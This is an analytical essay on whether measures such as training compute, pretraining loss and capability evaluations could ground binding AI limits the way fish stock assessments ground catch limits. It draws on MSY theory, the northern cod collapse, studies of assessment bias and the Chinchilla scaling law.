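# Whether scaling laws and dangerous-capability evaluations could serve AI as stock assessments serve fisheries

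## How a stock assessment becomes a catch limit, and what AI would need to match it

A stock assessment is a scientific estimate of the size and productivity of a fish stock, and of how hard people are fishing it. Regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere use these estimates to set legally binding catch limits. If states wanted to put binding limits on the companies that build the most advanced AI, they would need a measurement to base them on, and it is far from obvious that any existing measurement of AI is good enough.

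The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, its error in predicting text, and tests of whether it can do dangerous things. Judging them requires knowing in some detail what a stock assessment does.

### Data and models

Scientists can't count every fish in a sea, so they estimate the number from catch records, research surveys and the biology of the fish. For catch records, NOAA (2025), the US agency responsible for ocean fisheries, collects data from the fishery on where boats fished, with what gear and how much effort, what they caught and what they threw back. In surveys, which are independent of the fishery, a research vessel trawls the same grounds in the same way every year, so a smaller haul suggests fewer fish rather than a change in where skippers fished. Technicians also determine the ages of sampled fish, usually from growth rings in the ear bones.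 A shortage of three-year-olds, for example, suggests that spawning went badly three years ago.

Even a very good survey gives only a relative figure. A trawl takes some small fraction of the fish present, and the factor linking the haul to the stock is the survey's catchability, q. If the survey index is I and the biomass (the total weight of fish) is B, then I = qB, so assessors have to estimate q before they can convert hauls into tonnes of fish in the stock. Commercial fleets also have a catchability, and their catch equals q times effort times biomass. When boats get better sonar, their q rises, and an assessor who misses this will see steady catches and infer a steady stock even as the stock shrinks.

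An assessment model is a set of equations for how the stock grows and dies. Scientists adjust its parameters until the catches, indices and ages it implies resemble the ones they observed. They then use the fitted model to estimate past abundance and fishing intensity, and to project the stock forward. The available data limit how elaborate the model can be. Age-structured models follow each year's brood separately. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) explain in *Maximum Sustainable Yield* that such models need data on ages, lengths, growth, mortality, maturity and the selectivity of the main fishing gears. Assessors who lack these data use surplus production models, which need only catches and some index of abundance.

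Many stocks do not get even that. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the intergovernmental body that advises European governments on fishing, sorts stocks into six categories by how much scientists know about them. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) classes four of the six as data-limited, including stocks for which the only data are landings records.

### The Schaefer model and maximum sustainable yield

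The most widely used surplus production model comes from the American biologist Milner Schaefer. Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*, applied it to the halibut fishery of the North Pacific. The model treats a stock as a single lump of biomass:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − C

Here C is the catch per year. K, the carrying capacity, is the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off, and r is the rate at which a very small stock would grow. The term rB(1 − B/K) is the surplus production, the weight the stock would add in a year if nobody fished it. Surplus production is low when the stock is small, because there are few spawners, and when it is near K, because food and space run short.

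A catch is sustainable if it takes exactly the surplus, so that dB/dt = 0 and C = rB(1 − B/K). Plotted against B, this is a parabola that touches zero at B = 0 and at B = K. Its slope is r − 2rB/K, which vanishes at B = K/2. So the stock yields most when it stands at half its unfished size, and fisheries scientists call that size B_MSY. Putting K/2 back into the formula gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch the stock can in theory supply year after year:

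MSY = r × K/2 × (1 − 1/2) = rK/4

In this model, fishing mortality, F, is the catch divided by the biomass. At the peak it is F_MSY = (rK/4) ÷ (K/2) = r/2. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a set of teaching notes, gives the same result in terms of effort. Since F is catchability, q, times effort, the fleet's effort should be r/(2q).

B_MSY and F_MSY are reference points, values at which a rule requires somebody to act. They depend on the model as well as on the fish. Tsikliras and Froese compare Schaefer's curve, in which yield peaks at 50% of carrying capacity (K), with the 1970 Fox model, in which it peaks at 37%. Two teams that agreed on K could therefore disagree by about a quarter on B_MSY. A more awkward difficulty, which Tsikliras and Froese take from the older literature, is that scientists cannot determine MSY until fleets have fished well past it, because only then can they tell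 from the data where the curve peaked.

Governments adopted maximum sustainable yield (MSY) before the science was settled. The United States made it the basis of its High Seas Policy in 1949, five years before Schaefer published a way to calculate it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required its signatories to write the concept into their fisheries law. A 1995 UN agreement changed MSY from a target to a limit, so fisheries that had cut excessive effort to the MSY level were then supposed to keep effort below that level.

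### From a reference point to an allowed catch

QuantEcon shows why allowing a catch equal to MSY every year is a bad idea. With the catch fixed at rK/4, the only equilibrium is at K/2, and it is stable only from above. If a few poor years push the stock below K/2, it produces less than the quota removes, so it shrinks and then produces even less. In QuantEcon's simulations with random variation in growth, several stocks under a fixed quota fell to zero within a century. When the fleet instead took a constant fraction of the stock, stocks fluctuated around K/2 and recovered from bad years, because a smaller stock meant a smaller catch.

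Regulators therefore use a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns the assessment result into an allowed catch. A simple one permits fishing at F_MSY when the stock is at or above B_MSY, and below that lowers the rate in proportion:

F = F_MSY × B/B_MSY

A stock with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes has an MSY of 100,000 tonnes a year, a B_MSY of 500,000 tonnes and an F_MSY of 0.2. If past overfishing has cut the stock to 300,000 tonnes, it produces a surplus of 0.4 × 300,000 × 0.7 = 84,000 tonnes a year, so a fixed quota of 100,000 tonnes would shrink it further. The rule sets F at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which allows a catch of 36,000 tonnes and leaves 48,000 tonnes of that surplus to rebuild the stock.

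All this assumes that the assessors got the biomass right. The table keeps the true stock at 300,000 tonnes and varies only their estimate.

| Estimated biomass (tonnes) | F under the rule | Allowed catch (tonnes) | Change in the true stock over the year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.08 | 16,000 | +68,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.12 | 36,000 | +48,000 |
| 450,000 | 0.18 | 81,000 | +3,000 |
| 600,000 | 0.20 | 120,000 | −36,000 |

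Overestimating the stock by 50% raises the allowed catch from 36,000 to 81,000 tonnes, and recovery almost stops. The catch more than doubles because the estimate is used twice, first to set the fishing rate and then to convert that rate into tonnes. Below B_MSY, the allowed catch therefore grows with the square of the estimate, so an estimate 1.5 times the true value makes the allowed catch 2.25 times as large.

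The error does more harm if it persists. Suppose every year's assessment is 50% too high, though r and K are known correctly. The true stock then settles at about 308,000 tonnes, where the rule allows a catch equal to the 85,000 tonnes the stock produces each year. The assessors estimate about 462,000 tonnes, or 92% of B_MSY. Catches are steady and within the rule, and the stock looks nearly healthy. Only an independent check on the estimate would reveal that the recovery had stalled far short of the target.

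Rules used in practice follow the same pattern but have more parts. ICES advises fishing at F_MSY when the spawning stock (the mature fish) is at or above a trigger value, and lowers F in proportion when the stock is below it. Below a lower limit, B_lim, the stock runs a high risk of producing too few young. If the stock would not recover above B_lim within the forecast period even with no fishing, ICES advises zero catch.

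For cod in the western English Channel and the southern Celtic Seas, ICES (2025) lists an F_MSY of 0.29, a trigger of 5,800 tonnes and a B_lim of 4,200 tonnes. For a spawning stock of 5,000 tonnes, F would be 0.29 × 5,000/5,800 = 0.25, provided the stock was forecast to stay above B_lim. ICES considers its MSY reference points valid for five to ten years at most, because predators, prey and the climate all change but are mostly held constant in the models.

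### How the number becomes law

In the United States, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the federal fisheries law of 1976, turns the estimate into a quota through a series of ceilings. The first is the overfishing limit. For stocks with good data, the Gulf Council, one of the regional bodies that write fishery plans under the Act, calculates it as the yield from fishing the estimated biomass at F_MSY (*Acceptable Biological Catch control rule*, 2011). The second, the acceptable biological catch, is normally lower because it allows for scientific uncertainty. The third is the annual catch limit, which is binding. As NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* explains, councils may also choose a catch target below this limit, in case managers fail to hold the fleet exactly to the limit.

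Under the text of the Act at GovInfo, each council must appoint a scientific and statistical committee of government employees, academics and independent experts. The committee recommends the acceptable biological catch. This recommendation has legal weight because the council's annual catch limits "may not exceed" what the committee, or a peer review process, recommends. A council can set lower limits for economic or ecological reasons. The Secretary of Commerce reviews and approves fishery management plans, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the councils and NOAA then manage federal fisheries mainly by developing and enforcing the annual limits. The legislative history in PolicyRisk's *Contents of Fishery Management Plans* dates the requirement for annual limits to 2007, three decades after the Act.

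Policy choices affect the calculation at several points. The federal guidelines, in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's copy of *National Standard 1* (2017), let each council choose how much risk of overfishing to accept, and suggest a catch with at least a 50% chance of not causing it. They also let the council set the threshold below which a stock counts as "overfished" anywhere from half of B_MSY to B_MSY. The stock of 300,000 tonnes in the worked example would count as overfished if the threshold were B_MSY, but not if it were half of that. The committee may also depart from its control rule if it explains why.

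Under the guidelines, plans should also give the fisheries service power to close a fishery when catches reach the limit. If a fleet exceeds the limit for a stock that is rebuilding, the next year's limit should normally fall by the full excess.

None of these safeguards would catch the error in the worked example. With a true biomass of 300,000 tonnes, the overfishing limit is 0.2 × 300,000 = 60,000 tonnes. If the assessment estimates 450,000 tonnes, the calculated limit is 90,000. A council that allowed a catch of 81,000 tonnes would comply with the law but exceed the true overfishing limit by 21,000 tonnes.

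The Atlantic mackerel fishery shows how quickly a stock assessment can change a catch limit. In September 2025 government scientists found that the stock was no longer overfished, and the acceptable biological catch for 2026 rose from 3,200 to 10,714 tonnes. NOAA Fisheries (2026) subtracted 500 tonnes for Canadian catches, which left a US limit of 10,214, then subtracted 2,500 for recreational fishing and 610 as a buffer for management uncertainty. This left the commercial fleet with a target of 7,104 tonnes, up from 983. The changes took effect in mid-season, on 23 February 2026, about five months after the assessment.

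Europe separates the science from the law more sharply, because ICES only advises. In June 2025 it published advice for 2026 on 48 bottom-dwelling stocks, drawing on the work of hundreds of scientists (ICES, 2025). The advice is often a single figure, such as a catch of no more than 54,912 tonnes for northern hake (ICES, 2025).

In the EU, such a figure becomes binding when the Council, where national ministers sit, adopts a regulation on fishing opportunities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2025/202* (2025) is a typical step in that process. Where several states share a stock, they first have to negotiate. According to the UK government's record of one such negotiation between the EU, Norway and the UK, ICES advised a limit of at most 15,511 tonnes of Northern Shelf cod for 2025, and the delegations found it hard to translate that figure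 into limits for four management areas.

### What would play the same part in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its average error on text it has not seen is the pretraining loss. Post-training then shapes what the model can do. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The figure of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, often comes up in discussions of regulation.

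A coercive limit on AI is one that a state enforces by law, unlike a promise that a developer can withdraw. Fishery regulators limit the catch, which an inspector can weigh at the dock, and they derive that limit from the biomass, which scientists can only estimate. An AI limit would likewise need to restrict something that developers do and inspectors can check, such as using training compute, and regulators would need an estimate of danger to work out how much of it to allow. A cap on compute without that estimate would resemble a catch limit that somebody had picked without assessing the stock.

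The analogy has other limits. Fisheries rules mostly keep a stock above a minimum size, whereas an AI rule would keep some quantity below a maximum. AI also has nothing that corresponds to surplus production. A fish stock can replace what is caught up to a maximum rate, the MSY, which gives regulators a number that would exist without any law. Nobody should expect to find an MSY for AI. The nearest equivalent to a fisheries reference point would probably be a counterpart to B_lim, a level beyond which the risk of serious harm rises steeply.

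Still, the fisheries example helps the case for an AI measure in one respect, by showing that a law can depend on a quantity that nobody has directly observed, estimated with a disputed model and substantial error. Imprecision alone does not disqualify a measure of AI. The case depends instead on six premises, all of which must hold, at least roughly, for the measure to do what a stock assessment does in a fishery.

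1. Somebody can measure something relevant. In fisheries this is the laborious part, with survey ships, port samplers and an uncertain catchability. AI looks easier at first sight. Developers own the computers on which they train, so they can add up the FLOP, and they track the loss during pretraining anyway. "Relevant" is the word that could cause trouble, since a quantity can be easy to measure and have little to do with what a regulator worries about.

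2. The measure predicts harm. A fishery regulator has a short distance to cover. The harm is a depleted stock, the measure is the size of the same stock, and both come in tonnes. An AI regulator would start from operations, prediction errors or test scores and have to reach conclusions about, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The premise requires a relationship between the two that holds for models nobody has trained yet, because a limit that works only in hindsight can't prevent anything.

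3. A regulator can derive a reference point from it. It is not enough to know that more is worse. A binding rule needs a particular value, and a reason for that value which can survive a challenge from a company with a great deal to lose. Fisheries get theirs from the peak of a curve or from past lows in the stock, and then add a margin that is openly a matter of policy. But they learn where the peak is by overshooting it. A fishery can usually afford to do that once. Whether anyone could afford it with AI depends on how bad the first overshoot would be, so the premise really requires a way to place the line before anybody has crossed it.

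4. The measure stays informative once it is a limit. Fish do not change their habits to look more numerous in a survey. Fishers do respond to quotas, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council's copy of the guidelines lists misreporting and underreporting among the reasons to set catch targets low. The damage is limited as long as the biomass estimate also draws on surveys that fishers don't run. An AI developer facing a limit would have more room to adapt. It designs the thing under measurement, and it could look for ways to keep the capability while bringing down the number that the law counts.

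5. The parties accept whoever does the measuring. The Magnuson-Stevens Act specifies who may sit on a scientific committee and makes the members disclose their financial interests. ICES publishes its analyses, sends them to reviewers with no stake in the outcome, and has a committee of scientists from every member country agree the advice. These arrangements let a fleet or a government lose an argument about a quota and still abide by the result. In AI the developer usually holds the model, the training records and much of the expertise, so an outside assessor would need access as well as independence. A limit that covered several countries would also need an assessor whom rival governments trusted.

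6. Somebody notices errors and corrects them in time. Fisheries scientists expect to be wrong and reassess, and a stock usually leaves room for a late correction, because surviving fish breed. Pacific lingcod fell to about 27% of B_MSY in 1993, officials declared the stock overfished only in 1999, and by 2005 it had rebuilt. For AI the premise asks two things at once. Evidence of a bad limit has to turn up before the harm does, unlike the steady catches and reassuring estimates of the worked example. And the regulator has to be able to change the limit faster than developers can train the next few models, which may be a hard thing to ask of a procedure that, for mackerel, took five months with the rules already in place.

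## How well stock assessments have worked

The best-known case in the track record of stock assessments is the disaster in the northern cod fishery off southern Labrador and Newfoundland, once the largest cod fishery in the world. The Canadian government closed it in July 1992. Government scientists had assessed the stock for years, using both research surveys and catch records, and ministers had their estimates when they set the quotas.

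### The collapse of northern cod

Foreign trawlers had already depleted the northern cod stock once. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen by roughly three-quarters by 1977, when Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles. The government then set a cautious target of catching about a fifth of the stock each year. Through the early 1980s the assessments showed the stock growing, and companies invested in trawlers and processing plants for the bigger catches that scientists forecast. *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) counts this among the ways an assessment can do harm. An optimistic long-term forecast encourages too large a fleet, and an optimistic estimate of the present stock leads to quotas that are too high.

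In early 1989 government scientists sharply lowered their estimates of the stock. They concluded that fleets had for years been taking at least twice the intended share. If a stock is half as large as estimated, a catch meant to be a fifth of it is actually two-fifths.

One suspect was the commercial catch rate, the weight of cod that a trawler caught per hour of fishing. Assessors used it as an index of abundance alongside the surveys, which is reasonable as long as catchability stays constant. For cod it probably didn't. Cod gather in dense shoals, and as the stock shrank the survivors occupied less of the sea at much the same density. Skippers with sonar went where the fish were, so an hour's trawling still filled the net. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability and often describe it with a power law:

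catch rate = a × B^β

Here B is the biomass and a is a constant. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If β is 0.5, the catch rate falls by only 50% when the stock loses 75% of its biomass, and an assessor who assumes that β is 1 will think there are twice as many fish as there are. Inshore fishers set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive, so their catches fell in the mid-1980s while the offshore trawlers were still doing well.

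The role of misleading catch rates in the collapse may be somewhat overstated, though it has become a standard lesson. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the historical stock from research-vessel data alone and compared the result with estimates that used both sources. Commercial catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years. But Shelton also tried other relationships between catch rate and stock size, and found no evidence that the one assumed at the time was a significant factor in the collapse, so correcting that assumption alone would probably not have saved the fishery.

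Ministers then made things worse by setting quotas well above the scientific advice. For 1989 the scientists advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, less than half of the previous year's quota of 266,000. The government set 235,000, and by 1991 had come down only to about 190,000. Canadian law left the decision to the fisheries minister, who had reason to hesitate. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a polemic about how politics destroyed the fishery, cites an official audit in which 83% of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school, so few had much prospect of other work. Some 30,000 people still lost their jobs when the fishery eventually closed.

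Even the cause of the collapse was hard to determine from the data. Assessment biologists first concluded that natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing, had jumped. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, pointed out that this analysis treated survey errors for different ages of fish in the same year as independent, which they often aren't. A ship that happens to trawl through a dense shoal overcounts several ages at once, and the lower counts in the next survey then look like a jump in deaths. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993 and found that a shortage of young fish did not explain those collapses either. Most researchers now mainly blame overfishing, though *Signatures of the collapse and incipient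 recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* also mentions a long period of cold water.

Even in hindsight, ecologists have not found a reliable warning of collapse. Some looked for statistical signs that a collapse was approaching, such as rising year-to-year variance, and found them in the cod data for 1960–1992. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Boettiger and Hastings then showed that proper tests could not distinguish these signs from noise. The ecologists had also picked the series because it ended in a collapse.

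Northern cod have recovered very slowly. *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries* gives official estimates of 9,800 tonnes in 1995 and 481,300 tonnes in 2016. In 2019 the spawning stock was still only 48% of the limit reference point. Government scientists later revised their model and lowered the limit, which put the stock above it, so a good part of the recovery on paper came from this change. In 2024 the government reopened the commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

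### Checking old assessments against new ones

Northern cod is one notorious case. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) looked for similar errors in 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries.

Edgar and colleagues compared old biomass estimates with later estimates for the same year, because the true number of fish is unknown. For example, an assessment made in 2010 ends with a biomass for 2010. One made in 2018 reconstructs the stock's whole history, including 2010, with eight more years of data. The extra years help because fish that were too young to show up properly in 2010 have since appeared in catches and surveys at older ages. Edgar and colleagues made 756 such comparisons. Their main measure was depletion, the spawning biomass as a share of its historical maximum.

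On average, the original assessments put that share 11.5% too high. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. Some errors were much larger, with 17% of the old estimates more than 1.5 times the later figure and 8.5% more than twice as high. From one assessment to the next, the estimate for the same year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average, far more than one would expect from the individual models' uncertainty ranges.

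Managers could allow for the average error, but the largest errors endanger stocks. Under a control rule like the one in the worked example, an estimate of twice the true value can quadruple the allowed catch.

Errors were largest for the stocks in the worst condition. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks (those below a tenth of their maximum) had halved, while estimates for healthy stocks had risen by 23%. Bias was also larger where the sea was warming and where the data series was short. Among overfished stocks, biomass estimates were less reliable for the less valuable ones, presumably because agencies spend less on assessing them.

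Most of the error lay in the final year of each assessment, the year that managers act on. If the last few points of a flat series are too high, the series appears to end in an upturn. Edgar and colleagues call these upturns phantom recoveries, and found them common among overfished stocks. A manager who sees one overestimates the stock and also thinks it is growing, and so has two reasons to relax the quota. After correcting each stock for its past bias, Edgar and colleagues estimated that 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, compared with 13 in the latest assessments. The correction also raised the number of stocks below a fifth of their maximum biomass, where reproduction is likely to suffer, from 41 to 53.

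In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published alongside the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) blame models that assume depleted stocks are more productive than they are. These models predict that small stocks will recover quickly, so they show a recovery before it happens. Froese and Pauly also object that the models are too complex. A model can have more than 40 parameters, and modelers often can't estimate them all, so they fill the gaps with values that have worked before. When the evidence is doubtful, Froese and Pauly want managers to use the lower confidence limit instead of the central estimate. They seem to misreport one result. They write that 29% of the stocks officially classed as "maximally sustainably fished" are actually overfished, but the 29% in the study is the increase from 41 to 53 stocks, and the 12 additional stocks make up about 5% of the sample.

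Assessment scientists were more skeptical. In *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier than scientists thought* (West Hawaii Today, 2024, reprinted from the *New York Times*), Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth calls the findings "invalid", partly because the latest assessment may be as wrong as the earlier ones. This is a fair objection to the exact figures, but it doesn't show that the assessments are more accurate. If old and new models share a mistake, such as the wrong natural mortality, comparing them won't reveal it, so the true bias could be larger or smaller than 11.5%. And if two estimates for the same year typically differ by a factor of 1.4, at least one of them must be substantially wrong.

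Another problem with the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks is that some of it may come from how Edgar and colleagues sorted them. They used the latest estimates, which contain errors of their own. A stock whose latest estimate happens to be too low is more likely to be classed as depleted, and its older estimates will then look too high even if they were right. The opposite happens in the healthy group. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their state five years earlier, but that wouldn't remove the problem if the earlier values came from the same latest assessments. Sorting can't explain the 11.5%, though, because that average covers every stock.

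Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, gave a more practical reply in the same article, saying that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them. Some do, but Edgar and colleagues found no sign that the bias had shrunk in more recent assessments. Discovering depletion late can be expensive. Members of the team wrote in The Conversation (2024) that Australia's federal government set aside about A$24 million to buy back fishing permits in one fishery. They think it could probably have avoided this expense by recognizing the depletion a decade earlier.

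### Evidence that binding limits rebuild stocks

Hilborn is also the lead author of the best-known defense of stock assessments, *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020). The paper gathered trends for assessed stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and were near their target levels. Regions with less developed management had about three times the fishing pressure and half the abundance.

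The figures are consistent with assessment and management working, but they can't prove it. Countries that assess their stocks tend to be rich and can also afford patrol boats, observers and compensation for idle crews. The abundance trends also come from assessments, and Froese and Pauly suggest that phantom recoveries may have distorted the results of this kind of study. Still, the critics' own data show some improvement. In the latest assessments that Edgar and colleagues used, average biomass fell from 50% of the maximum in 1980 to 35% in 2006, then rose to 47% by 2017. Healthy stocks accounted for the rise, while overfished ones stayed low.

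The OECD's *Towards sustainable fisheries management* reports similarly mixed results for the countries it covers, which are mostly rich. In these countries, 81% of the stocks with a conclusive assessment are healthy, but only 59% are large enough for optimal productivity. The OECD also argues that managers can't set an effective catch limit for a stock without an assessment, because they wouldn't know how much the fleet could safely take. Hilborn estimates that about half of the world's stocks have no assessment.

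Comparing similar stocks under different laws gives stronger evidence. In *Regulating Biological Resources*, the economists Frank and Oremus (2025) compared American stocks with European ones. Since 1996, American law has required a rebuilding plan for any stock that falls below a scientific threshold, often half of B_MSY. The plan must normally aim to restore the stock within ten years, with at least a 50% chance of success. The EU had an equivalent threshold but adopted no comparable duty to rebuild until 2013, and did not fully implement it until 2020. Frank and Oremus compared how American and European stocks fared after falling below the threshold between 1990 and 2016. Their difference-in-differences method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the law, as they did in the five years before falling below the threshold.

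Six to ten years after falling below the threshold, American stocks with rebuilding plans had an estimated 52% more biomass than they would have had without the plans. The 95% range, based on the standard error, is roughly 16% to 100%, so a positive effect is much more certain than its size. In the first five years, the difference was about 10% and could have been due to chance.

A second comparison looked at American stocks in two periods. Before 1989, stocks that fell below the threshold lost a further 45% of their biomass over the following five to ten years. After 1995, stocks that fell below it roughly doubled. This comparison is weaker because other things besides the law changed between the two periods, but its result agrees with the first.

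The outcome in both comparisons is an estimated biomass, so phantom recoveries could in principle have produced the result. Frank and Oremus checked raw survey data, which don't pass through an assessment model, and found the recovery there too. This is probably the paper's most important finding for readers of Edgar and colleagues.

Rebuilding plans are supposed to work by reducing catches, but Frank and Oremus could not detect a clear fall in catches even though biomass rose. Part of the explanation seems to be New England, where fleets often exceeded their limits. Without the New England stocks, fishing mortality fell by about 12% relative to Europe. Across all regions, stocks tended to recover better when fleets stayed within the limits and when safety margins were larger, although these are only correlations. Catches did not fall consistently for stocks that crossed the threshold in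 the late 1990s, when councils were still learning to apply the law. They fell by 30 to 60% for stocks that crossed it from 2000 on, and those stocks account for most of the recovery.

Fishers often benefited as well. Frank and Oremus estimate that at least 69% of the stocks that completed a rebuilding plan brought in more revenue over the whole period, discounted at 5% a year, than they would have without one. That estimate leaves out stocks that never finished rebuilding, so it somewhat overstates the policy's benefits.

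The European stocks in this comparison were also assessed with similar methods. The American stocks did better because the law required action when a stock fell below the threshold.

### The political origin of maximum sustainable yield

The American threshold is a fraction of B_MSY, and the United States adopted the concept of MSY in 1949, before anybody could calculate it. The historian Carmel Finley, in *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011), attributes the hurry to diplomacy. American officials wanted to keep Japanese boats away from Alaskan salmon and also wanted American tuna boats to go on fishing off Latin America. MSY supported both aims, because newcomers had no claim to a share of a fishery that was already taking the maximum, as the Americans said of salmon, and a coastal state had no scientific ground for keeping foreigners out until somebody showed that the maximum was being taken,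 which nobody had done for tuna.

The doctrine also made uncaught fish look like waste, so what sounds like a limit became a target. Finley therefore blames overfishing more on government policy than on the greed of individual fishers.

The Canadian biologist Peter Larkin had attacked MSY on scientific grounds in 1977, in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. A stock is often a mixture of local populations, and a fishing rate that suits the average population can wipe out the least productive ones. Fish of different species eat each other, so fleets can't take the maximum from all of them at once. The largest catch is also seldom the most profitable, because the last few tonnes cost so much to find.

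The concept is still in use half a century after Larkin's epitaph for it. Its defenders mostly accept Larkin's points but propose a different use for MSY. The fisheries scientist Pamela Mace argued in 2001 that F_MSY is a poor target but a good upper limit, in line with the 1995 UN agreement. Fishing below it protects weaker populations, leaves more food for predators and costs less per tonne.

Frank and Oremus add that MSY remains in use partly because regulators can calculate it. Economists would rather aim for the maximum economic yield, the catch at which profit is highest, which usually means leaving more fish in the sea. But calculating that yield takes data on each vessel's costs, which are often confidential or don't exist.

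Even Froese and Pauly, who strongly criticize current models, want to return to something close to Schaefer's two-parameter curve rather than abandon stock assessment. Froese helped run a test on nearly 100 stocks, in which this curve matched the observed catches and biomasses better than a widely used complex model did, especially for depleted stocks.

Finley's history explains why governments chose MSY, but whether F_MSY is a sensible ceiling today is a separate question. MSY's origin still had lasting effects. Diplomats had found it convenient as a target, and it took 46 years to become a limit in international law, during which fleets overfished heavily.

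### When a biased measure is good enough

American fish stocks recovered under stock assessments, even though the assessments are biased and have a flawed political history. A measure of AI with the same flaws could therefore still support a useful legal limit. But the American stocks recovered under particular conditions, most of which were missing in Newfoundland.

The law has to attach a consequence to a stock assessment, one that officials can't easily set aside. Canada's fisheries minister could set a catch limit nearly twice what scientists advised, whereas an American fishery council may not exceed its scientists' recommendation. Fleets also have to comply, and in New England much of the benefit was lost because they didn't.

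Regulators also need some evidence that comes from neither the regulated industry nor the model used to set the limit. Research surveys are noisy, but Shelton used them to check commercial catch rates, and Frank and Oremus used them to rule out the possibility that an apparent recovery wasn't real.

The safety margin has to suit the actual errors, which can be much larger than the ones modelers report. Frank and Oremus describe a Mid-Atlantic rule that sets fishing at 75% of F_MSY for stocks above the threshold. That margin is enough for an overestimate of up to a third, which is well above the average error that Edgar and colleagues found, but it would not have been enough for the 17% of assessments that were more than 50% too high.

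Finally, regulators need time to find the mistake and recover from it. American stocks took about five years to do clearly better than European ones, and northern cod spent 32 years under a moratorium. AI regulators could not assume that such delays would be survivable, so they would need either to make smaller errors than fisheries scientists have or to leave much wider safety margins.

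## What scaling laws predict and what they leave unpredicted

A developer can make a good estimate of a large language model's pretraining loss before training it, usually by training many much smaller models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending the curve. AI researchers can forecast little else about a model as accurately, so loss is a sensible place to start examining the first two premises, that somebody can measure something relevant and that the measure predicts harm. Loss is easy to measure, but its relevance and its power to predict harm are much more doubtful.

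### The Chinchilla formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which is impossible because people's writing isn't fully predictable.

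A scaling law is a fitted formula for this loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, the largest more than 200 times the size of the smallest, and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

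The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula has gone by that name since. For a model of that size it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the first model takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the second about 6 × 10^25, a hundred times as much. That increase halves the loss above the floor, E. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. It would be hard to guess from those figures how differently the two models would behave.

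The research behind the formula passed at least one serious test. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for the compute it had used, and that a model a quarter of the size with four times the data would do better. That model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

But the constants were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and color of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the other constants changed too. With their constants, the two worked cases come to 1.97 and 1.89. Before rounding, the gap between the two fits is about twice as large for the larger model as for the smaller one, as expected when two slightly different curves are extended.

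Part of the trouble was that the original paper had rounded its exponents. The rest came from a setting that made the fitting software stop before it had found the best values. Stopping early also made the error bars much too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues worked out that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify error bars that narrow, and it had probably done fewer than 500. Edgar and colleagues found the same fault in fish stock assessments.

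### How far a loss forecast can stretch

A regulator would care most about the largest models, which lie furthest from the data. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their larger ones, and left this for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to runs with less compute and using it to predict runs with more. The formula described the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The fitting also involves some guesswork. The software searches for the best constants from a grid of starting points, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers chose the grid by rule of thumb.

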